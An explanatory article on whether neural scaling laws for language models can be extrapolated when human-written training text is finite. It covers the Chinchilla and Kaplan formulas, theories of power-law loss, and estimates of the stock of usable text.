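# Can neural scaling laws be extrapolated indefinitely when good training data is finite?

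## What a scaling law predicts and what extrapolating it assumes

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a neural network's error to the size of the network, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. The best-known laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The error of these models falls along a smooth curve as the three inputs grow, so developers train a batch of small models, fit the formula to the results and forecast how a far larger and more expensive model will perform. People disagree about how far the curve can be extended, mainly because the training data includes text written by people, which is limited in supply and much of which is poor.

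Training starts from a network whose internal numbers, called parameters, are random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network processes a huge collection of text and at every point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed.

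The law predicts the loss, L, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

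### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, set out the most widely used formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. No model can get below it, because several words could often come next in human text. The term A/N^α is the loss added because a limited model cannot represent every pattern in the language. The term B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, since the model has seen only a sample of text and taken a limited number of training steps. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

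Fitting the formula to the team's experiments gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its model-size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of about 1.94. The table compares this with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about as much computing power to train, and two hypothetical runs with 100 times Chinchilla's computing power.

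| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100×, model and data both grow | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100×, only the model grows | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.87 |

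Loss falls slowly with scale. Halving the model-size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. In the last row, where the amount of text stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in computing power brings only about half the improvement of the balanced run. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.85, which is higher than the balanced run's. The formula therefore implies that a fixed dataset limits improvement, however much text exists.

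### Compute and the 20-token rule

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives a simple estimate, C ≈ 6ND. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about four more. The total is about six operations for each of the N parameters on each of the D training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the estimate against a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10 percent. For Chinchilla, the estimate is 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

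Since compute depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model only by using fewer tokens, and vice versa. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. In the Chinchilla formula, this is the point where 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1 percent more tokens, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, N and D should both grow as the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

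Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of 1 billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens, one of 10 billion on about 205 billion, and one of 1 trillion on about 21 trillion. These estimates led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The constants in their published formula, however, imply a best ratio of about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and traced the mismatch to a fitting algorithm that had stopped too early. Their refit has a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which bring the best ratio back to about 20. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original 1.94, but that loss is only 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 under the original constants.

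The rule describes how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with the rule and reports that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, while Meta's Llama 3 8B had about 1,900. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheap to run, but this uses far more text than following the rule would.

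### How two teams got two different laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To isolate the effect of one input, the team kept the others plentiful. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the losses fell on nearly straight lines, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. The team concluded that extra compute should go mostly into model size, with ten times the compute used to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on only 300 billion tokens each.

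Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. They took the lowest loss reached by any run at each level of compute, looked for the best model size under each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above. As compute increased, the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew at roughly the same rate under all three methods. They tested this result by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, with about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

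Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's team not matching the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to the length of each run. This turned out to matter little. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues rebuilt the Kaplan experiment and corrected it one step at a time, measuring the exponent that links the best model size to compute. On their larger dataset, it started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the operations in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, an opening phase of gradually rising learning rates that had been far too long for small models. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, which is Hoffmann's value.

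Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap instead to how Kaplan counted parameters. The count excluded the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. More recent experiments suggest this mattered less than tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. But they could not estimate a law reliably when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. How much each cause contributed remains unsettled, though the equal-growth result has held up. It is a concern for anyone extrapolating that the way researchers counted parameters and tuned very small models changed the advice for the largest ones.

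### What an extrapolation takes for granted

Extrapolating a scaling law to a larger training run assumes that every token is new, all tokens come from one fixed distribution, the training recipe stays the same, and the fitted form holds outside the measured range.

**The formula assumes that every token is new.** D counts tokens processed, so the formula treats one pass over a trillion tokens the same as ten passes over 100 billion. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, identify this as the reason it gives poor guidance when text is scarce. The original experiments nearly met the assumption, since each used less than one epoch, or full pass, of the collection as a whole, although Chinchilla's own training went over the small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. Besides ignoring that repeated tokens are worth less than new ones, the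 formula implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount, because its data term does not contain N. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, measured this increase with between 100 and 400 million unique tokens and found that it grows with the size of the model.

Whether data counts as new also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of 1,000 documents, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and compared the parameter adjustments that originals and copies produced. The adjustments for a document and its translation were aligned in strong models, but in weak models they were often no more alike than those for two unrelated documents. A collection without literal duplicates may therefore contain a growing number of effective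 repeats as models improve, and experiments on small models would not reveal this.

Extrapolating a scaling law assumes that all tokens come from one distribution. Loss is averaged over a particular body of text, and the fitted constants apply to that text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on another web collection and on computer code, and found nearly the same optimal split of compute between parameters and tokens, so that split seems to carry over from one kind of text to another. But if developers use the best text first and then turn to worse text within a single run, the data exponent β was measured on the good tokens and may not describe the rest. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data were of high quality.

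**The recipe stays the same.** The recipe includes the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, that algorithm's settings, and the way text is split into tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a fitted power law as a summary of one regime, which includes all these choices. A better recipe may extract more from the same text and do better than the old curve predicts, so a departure from the curve does not prove that progress has slowed. Hoffmann and colleagues said they hoped future methods would raise the exponents.

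Extrapolating a scaling law assumes that the fitted formula holds outside the measured range, but a formula can match every run in an experiment and still mispredict runs outside that range. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast the loss of three larger ones, of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters. The forecasts were off by 5.2 percent on average. On a loss near 2, that is about 0.1, which is more than the formula's whole model-size term for the Chinchilla model. Adding an exponent that lets model size and data interact cut the error to 0.7 percent, but on a second set of runs it only cut the error from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the uncertainty also grows with distance from the fitted runs.

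### Two arguments against following the curve

The objection from data is an attack on those assumptions, above all on the claims that tokens are new and alike. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A scaling law predicts steadily lower loss only if training data grow along with the model.
2. The law counts each token as new and as good as the tokens before it.
3. Good human text is finite, and what is left after the best of it is uneven in quality.
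4. Repeated text, poorer text and text produced by models cannot replace new, good text.
5. Therefore nobody can follow the curve indefinitely.

The first two steps follow from the formula, and the supply of text can be counted. The argument depends mostly on the claim about replacements, and specifically on how much they add. The stock of text sets the limit if a second pass over a page is worth nothing, but the limit moves outward if that pass is worth nearly as much as the first. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic grants that repetition and better algorithms will help, but calls them one-off gains, whereas the demand for data multiplies every time compute does. The 20-token rule partly supports this view, because a method that made each token worth ten would allow only one further hundredfold increase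 in compute before developers needed another such method. The believer replies that models can produce training data themselves, partly because judging an answer is easier than finding it.

A separate objection comes from biology:

1. If scale alone produced intelligence, animals with larger brains, or with more experience to learn from, would be the more intelligent ones.
2. Often they are not. Elephants have larger brains than people, crows solve hard problems with very small ones, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model processes.
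3. So something other than scale, such as the brain's structure or its way of learning, makes the difference.
4. Therefore larger networks trained on more data will not become intelligent through scale alone.

This argument is against the belief that lower loss leads to intelligence, so it could be entirely correct without changing any forecast of loss. It also compares brains of different designs, while a scaling law describes one design at different sizes. Evidence from animals can support the opposite view too. Patel's believer cites evidence that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain enlarged to its mass.

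### Three meanings of "indefinitely"

Taken literally, extrapolating the curve indefinitely means that loss keeps falling forever. Under the Chinchilla formula it does, but by ever smaller amounts and never below a fixed floor. From Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, all future growth in models and data together could lower the loss by no more than 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas with no floor, but wrote that the trends must level off because natural language is never fully predictable. Near the floor, all ways of dividing a budget do about equally well, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out, so developers can no longer use the formula to decide what to build. These limits would apply even if text were unlimited, so the argument from finite data is correct but not needed to reject the literal claim.

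A developer planning the next model needs loss to stay predictable only for another two or three orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, the shortage of text does matter. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, 100 times the compute requires ten times the data, and 1,000 times the compute requires about thirty times the data. The difference between 1.81 and 1.87 in the table is a first estimate of how much higher the loss would be without that data, and it doesn't account for repeated text or better methods.

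Other people who talk about scaling indefinitely are concerned with whether models will keep getting better at mathematics, programming or research. Loss is an imperfect guide to these abilities. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.06 in predicted loss but by more than seven points on MMLU. Lourie and colleagues report that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data, but that this relationship breaks down when the data change. A shortage of good text would force such a change. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve with scale in a regular way. Later training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, can also raise a model's abilities without further pretraining.

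## Why loss follows a power law, and where the curve must bend

The Chinchilla formula describes how loss fell in past experiments but does not explain why. Extrapolating it requires an explanation, because whatever produces the curve also determines where it bends. The main thing to explain is the power law, under which each tenfold increase in data divides the data term by the same number. For an exponent of 0.28, that number is about 1.9, whether the data grows from one billion tokens to ten billion or from one trillion to ten trillion. Hutter pointed out in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) that ordinary statistical estimation of a fixed set of quantities gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1, and neural networks improve more slowly than that.

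Researchers have proposed two main kinds of explanation for the power law. In one, the model approximates a smooth function, and loss falls slowly because the data vary in many independent directions. In the other, the model learns a long list of skills and facts, and loss falls slowly because each one is rarer than the last.

### Approximating a smooth function

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the textbook problem of approximating a function on a d-dimensional cube using a model with N adjustable pieces. The function assigns a number to every point of the cube, as temperature does to every point in a room.

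1. Cut the cube into N small cubes with sides of length s. Since N = 1/s^d, halving the side takes 2^d times as many cubes.
2. Use a linear approximation inside each small cube. If the function is smooth, the error shrinks in proportion to s².
3. A loss based on squared error then shrinks in proportion to s⁴. The next-token loss does the same, because near the correct probabilities it rises with the square of the error.
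4. Since s = 1/N^(1/d), the loss is proportional to 1/N^(4/d).

The exponent is therefore 4/d. In 4 dimensions, doubling the number of pieces halves the loss. In 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times as many pieces.

To apply this to language, Sharma and Kaplan looked at activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the points may lie near a surface with far fewer, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The dimension of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension, and researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points.

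The theory matched results on artificial tasks well. When Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. A small image classifier also fit the theory, but language models did not fit it well. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's earlier team had measured for model size implies about 53 dimensions, while the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4 divided by the dimension is only a lower bound on the exponent when the function is simpler than a typical one. But the bound is so loose here that the result only weakly supports the theory. The method used to measure dimension is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

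In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from model size to data. If D training examples are scattered over the surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks in proportion to 1/D^(1/d). If a model fills the gaps smoothly, its errors shrink with that distance, so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to d. In their image experiments, the exponent depended on the inputs. Switching datasets or adding noise changed it strongly, but merging the categories into broader ones did not.

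### Learning ever rarer things

Hutter studied the simplest learner that could produce a power law. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, which always has the same label. The learner memorises the label of every feature it sees and makes errors only on new features. After n examples, it has seen most features that occur more than once per n examples and few that are much rarer, so its error rate is roughly the combined frequency of the rare ones.

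How fast that error falls depends on how the frequencies are distributed. Many natural quantities, including word frequencies, roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the kth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a) for some positive a. Hutter showed that the error then falls in proportion to 1/n^(a/(1+a)).

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the skills and facts a language model learns, which it calls quanta. It assumes that a model learns each one only after seeing a certain number of examples that require it. Suppose a = 1, each example requires one skill, and learning a skill takes 100 examples. The kth skill then has a frequency of 0.608/k², where the 0.608 makes the frequencies add up to 1. In 10,000 examples, the seventh skill occurs about 124 times and the eighth about 95 times, so the model learns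 seven skills.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Frequency of the rarest learned skill | Share of examples needing an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 1 in 81 | 8.1% |
| 1 million | 77 | 1 in 9,800 | 0.78% |
| 100 million | 779 | 1 in 1 million | 0.078% |

If every unlearned skill adds the same loss whenever an example requires it, the loss above the floor is proportional to the last column. A hundredfold increase in data divides this loss by ten, so the exponent is 1/2, as a/(1+a) predicts. When a is smaller, rare skills make up more of the total and loss falls more slowly. The Chinchilla data exponent of 0.28 corresponds to an a of about 0.39.

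A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online post about the limits of compute and data, used this idea to explain why models keep improving after trillions of tokens. Some things appear only once in every hundred billion tokens, and after a model learns them, it still has to learn things that appear once in every trillion.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a bit string was odd or even. The error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different points, and the average error across subtasks followed a smooth power law. Total loss can therefore fall smoothly even when individual abilities improve suddenly.

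The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped them by the parameter adjustments each would cause. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the measured scaling law implied −1.08. That difference is within the uncertainty, which was at least 0.2. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes, so either most tokens depend on several skills or models do not learn in discrete pieces.

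The simple version also gets the relation between the exponents wrong. It implies an exponent of a for model size and a/(1+a) for data, so the data exponent should always be smaller. Sharma and Kaplan noted that measured data exponents are almost always slightly larger. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, the model-size exponent of 0.35 would imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a possible fix, a "Domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training steps, so the exponent for steps is a itself. This is closer to published results, although the paper does not present the Domino model as a full description.

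Both families of theory may be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both from a single model in which data form clusters of many sizes. If clusters are easy to approximate, the scarcity of small clusters limits the loss, as in the rare-skills theory; otherwise, the smooth-function theory applies.

### Deriving the exponent from language

Neither family could predict a language model's exponent from the text alone. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text alone. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding text gets longer. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its long-run limit by an amount proportional to 1/n^g. The second is how quickly the statistical link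 between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n apart, the strength of the link is proportional to 1/n^h.

In a sample of D tokens, random noise in any measured correlation is proportional to 1/√D. Correlations at distance n shrink as 1/n^h, so they stand out from the noise only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2h)). By this argument, a model can use only that much context. If it quickly learns to use all of it, the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/n^g at that distance, or 1/D^(g/(2h)).

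For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team measured g = 0.325 and h = 0.88. Doubling the usable context then takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 20 percent. The predicted data exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within their margins of error, with the loss curves of models the team trained from scratch. The team estimated g from the losses of the best-trained models, so the test was not wholly independent of them, but several network designs gave consistent values.

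If this theory is right, the exponent depends mainly on the text. Better networks of the current kind would lower the whole curve without making it steeper, contrary to what Hoffmann's team hoped. Cagnetta and colleagues say there may be an exception, because on some artificial hierarchical data a different kind of network learns faster than their formula allows.

The experiments covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models use contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations already begin to follow a different exponent beyond about 32 tokens. By the same formula, a change in h would change the exponent of the loss, and a curve fitted to smaller datasets would not predict that change.

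### Three ways for the curve to bend

If the dataset stops growing while the model keeps growing, both families of theories predict that loss will plateau. In the smooth-function theory, the gaps between training examples stay the same size, and a larger model cannot fill them. In the rare-skills theory, the model never learns the skills in the tail of the distribution. In the table above, a model trained on 1 million examples cannot learn the 78th skill, however large it is, so its loss stays at the level set by the missing 0.78 percent.

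The rare-skills theory also explains why a shortage of data harms large models more than small ones. A small model lacks the capacity for rare skills, so it loses little when the data do not contain them. Xu and colleagues used this reasoning to replace the Chinchilla formula with one in which model size and data interact, and the new formula fitted their experiments with limited data much better.

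The curve bends differently if there is only a finite amount to learn. When Hutter gave the learner a fixed number of equally common features, the error fell exponentially, faster than any power law. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found something similar in a mathematical model whose data come from M hidden features. The loss follows a power law while the numbers of examples and parameters are both far below M, and levels off if only one of them grows. But if the model has more than M parameters and the data contain no noise, the loss drops rapidly to zero as the number of examples approaches M. The model is a form of linear regression and, unlike a language model, does not learn its own features. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this drop in published results for language models, which suggests that language models are still far from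 reaching M.

The exponent can also change partway along the curve. Sharma and Kaplan describe data shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in another. A small model sees only the wide directions, but a large enough one begins to resolve the thickness. The effective dimension then rises and the exponent falls. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves with such changes. With a single break, it is:

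y = E + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the input that grows, E is the limit and b sets the height of the curve. The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x₁ and c₀ + c₁ well above it. f determines how gradually the exponent changes. If c₀ is 0.3 and c₁ is −0.2, a tenfold increase in x divides the gap between the loss and E by about 2 well below the break, but only by about 1.26 well above it.

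Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas to smaller runs and compared their forecasts for larger ones. Theirs was the most accurate on 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while no rival was best on more than 14 percent of either. Accurate forecasts are better evidence than a close fit, since a curve with enough breaks can match almost any data. But the formula cannot be used to predict a sharp break far beyond the data. When x is much smaller than x₁, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so many values of x₁ and c₁ fit equally well. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes a related objection to methods that produce a single best-fit curve, because extrapolation is inherently uncertain.

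### Where Kaplan's laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues found that their own scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. One law predicted that loss would fall in proportion to 1/C^0.050 when developers used compute, C, optimally. Another predicted that it would fall in proportion to 1/D^0.095 when the amount of data, D, was the limit. Because their recipe increased data only in proportion to C^0.26, the data law implied that loss could fall only in proportion to about 1/C^0.025. With enough compute, the first law therefore predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed.

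The team estimated that the crossing occurs at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, 1 trillion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. A petaflop-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them is about 9 × 10²³ operations. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Recalculating the crossing from the rounded constants in their paper gives about 100,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.5.

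Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make its loss, 1.7, a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language.

Later work undercut the conjecture. Chinchilla was already close to the crossing in both compute and tokens, and *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest models of 2024 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times the compute at the crossing. The contradiction also came mostly from the advice to add data slowly. If data grow as the square root of compute (C), as Hoffmann's team recommended, the lowest loss the data allow falls in proportion to 1/C^0.048, nearly matching the compute law. The contradiction returns if developers run out of new text, because the compute law still predicts improvement that the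 data law rules out.

### How close 300 trillion tokens would come to the floor

The Chinchilla formula has a floor, so we can calculate how close finite data would bring a model to it. For an infinitely large model, the model-size term disappears and the distance from the floor is the data term, B/D^β. If that model trained once on 300 trillion tokens, which is in the range of estimates for the stock of usable human text, the distance would be 410.7/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28, or 0.036, with the published constants and 2,085.43/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658, or 0.011, with the refit.

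| Fit | Floor | Data term at 300 trillion tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.69 | 0.036 | 1.73 |
| Chinchilla, unrounded constants | 1.693 | 0.031 | 1.72 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.011 | 1.83 |
| Kaplan and colleagues' data law | none | not applicable | 0.85 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments in the source file of Hoffmann's paper. The main difference is in the data exponent, which is 0.2849 instead of 0.28, and at this scale it reduces the gap by a seventh. The refit leaves less than a third of the published gap, so it implies that 300 trillion tokens would bring a model much closer to the limit.

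The uncertainty in the floor's position is larger than these gaps. The two estimates differ by 0.12, more than three times the larger gap. The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, nearly three times the refit's gap. Researchers have only inferred the floor from how the curve flattens over the range they have tested, and a curve with a lower floor and a smaller exponent can look much the same over that range.

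The choice of formula strongly affects the predicted loss. Kaplan's law, which has no floor, predicts a loss of 0.85 at 300 trillion tokens, half of what the Chinchilla fits predict. The two teams used different text and tokenized it differently, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but the missing floor is the main cause of the difference.

A longer context can also lower the floor on the same text. In the framework of Cagnetta and colleagues, a model that predicts each token from only the n preceding tokens cannot have a loss below the uncertainty that remains after n tokens, and that uncertainty falls as n grows.

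### Why a small gap in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens requires no rare ability. So although a gap of 0.011 or 0.036 is small beside a loss of about 1.8, it does not show that 300 trillion tokens would teach a model almost everything that text contains.

Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and without it the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7 percent, which is a loss of about 5. If learning the skill makes the model nearly certain of the answer, the average loss falls by only 0.000005. A gap of 0.036 in average loss could then come from about 7,000 such skills, and a gap of 0.011 from about 2,000. The assumed loss is realistic, since Michaud and colleagues found that tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 contributed most of the average loss in the models they examined.

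Kaplan and colleagues made the same point with a thought experiment. If someone added a string of random tokens to every training text, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, although no model would be worse at language. The useful measure is the distance from the floor, and a small reduction in that distance could mean a large improvement in quality. With the published constants, Chinchilla's data term is 0.163, so reaching 0.036 would remove 78 percent of it. With the refit constants, the term is 0.075, and reaching 0.011 would remove 86 percent.

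The remaining loss could also come from details that hardly matter, such as the serial numbers of obscure products or one author's misspellings. The formula does not distinguish between a reduction in loss from learning a rare method of proof and an equal reduction from memorising a telephone number.

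## How much text exists and how fast training uses it

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimate that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Their full paper of the same name first appeared in 2022 with a much lower estimate, and the team rewrote it in 2024.

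### How Epoch AI counted the text

The estimate starts from the part of the web that search engines can reach.

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The 95 percent interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. The team measured this on Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages from which developers build most open training sets.
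3. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the average page holds about 1,750 tokens and the whole index about 440 trillion. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
4. Much of this text is useless for training. The team judged that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without significantly weakening the model.
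5. A model can go over the same text several times. The team treated this as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5.

A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens, and three passes over them make roughly 300 trillion. The earlier calculation treated all 300 trillion tokens as distinct, so it overestimated how close they would bring a model to the loss floor.

The range of 10 to 40 percent rests on a few experiments. In one that Villalobos and colleagues cite, ordinary filters cut a Common Crawl sample to 20 percent of its size, and models did best when researchers then discarded half of what remained. In another, careful filtering and removal of duplicates produced a web collection of 5 trillion tokens that worked better as training data than collections chosen by people. This second result is one reason the forecast changed. The 2022 version assumed that good text was about half web pages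 and half books, papers and similar sources. That gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens, which was forecast to run out by 2024. Counting filtered web pages as good text raised the stock about fivefold, and counting repeated passes raised it again.

A stricter filter would lower the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl alone contains 130 trillion tokens (interval 100 to 260 trillion). Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* cites a count of about 240 trillion tokens collected before 2023. That count comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text. The project's best training set kept only about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent. Many of the discarded pages were duplicates, so this percentage is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But if only 1.6 percent of the 510 trillion tokens were worth keeping, about 8 trillion would remain, roughly half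 of what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. How strictly developers should filter depends on how much compute they have.

The stock also grows slowly. The amount of text on an average web page grows by 2 to 4 percent a year, and so does the number of internet users. Google's index has hardly changed in size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, while the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At 5 percent a year, the stock would double in 14 years, whereas training sets were doubling in under ten months. If the stock grew by 20 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the extra text after a decade would cover only one more year of growth in training sets.

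A growing web does not necessarily mean more human writing, because some of the new text is machine-made. When the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled web data for its latest models, it removed pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

### Private text, video and closed doors

The public web is only part of what people have recorded. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates before any adjustment for quality or repetition.

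| Source | Trillion tokens | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| All text online, including private text | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 | not estimated |

Most private text is on social networks and in messaging apps, with about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens in each category. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubted that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would violate the writers' privacy and competing companies control the platforms. Much of this text is probably also worse than ordinary web text.

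The figures for images and video assume that one image, or one second of video, is worth about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, 1,350 trillion tokens is about 1.4 million years of video. The rate is a rough convention, and the stock would be larger if a model could extract more from each second. It is also uncertain how much a model can learn about language or reasoning from video. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that current pretraining suits text because the model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens, whereas the number of possible next video frames is vastly larger. Developers already mix text with visual data. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that training on text and images together improved the model's handling of both, and that adding a small share of images early worked better than adding them late.

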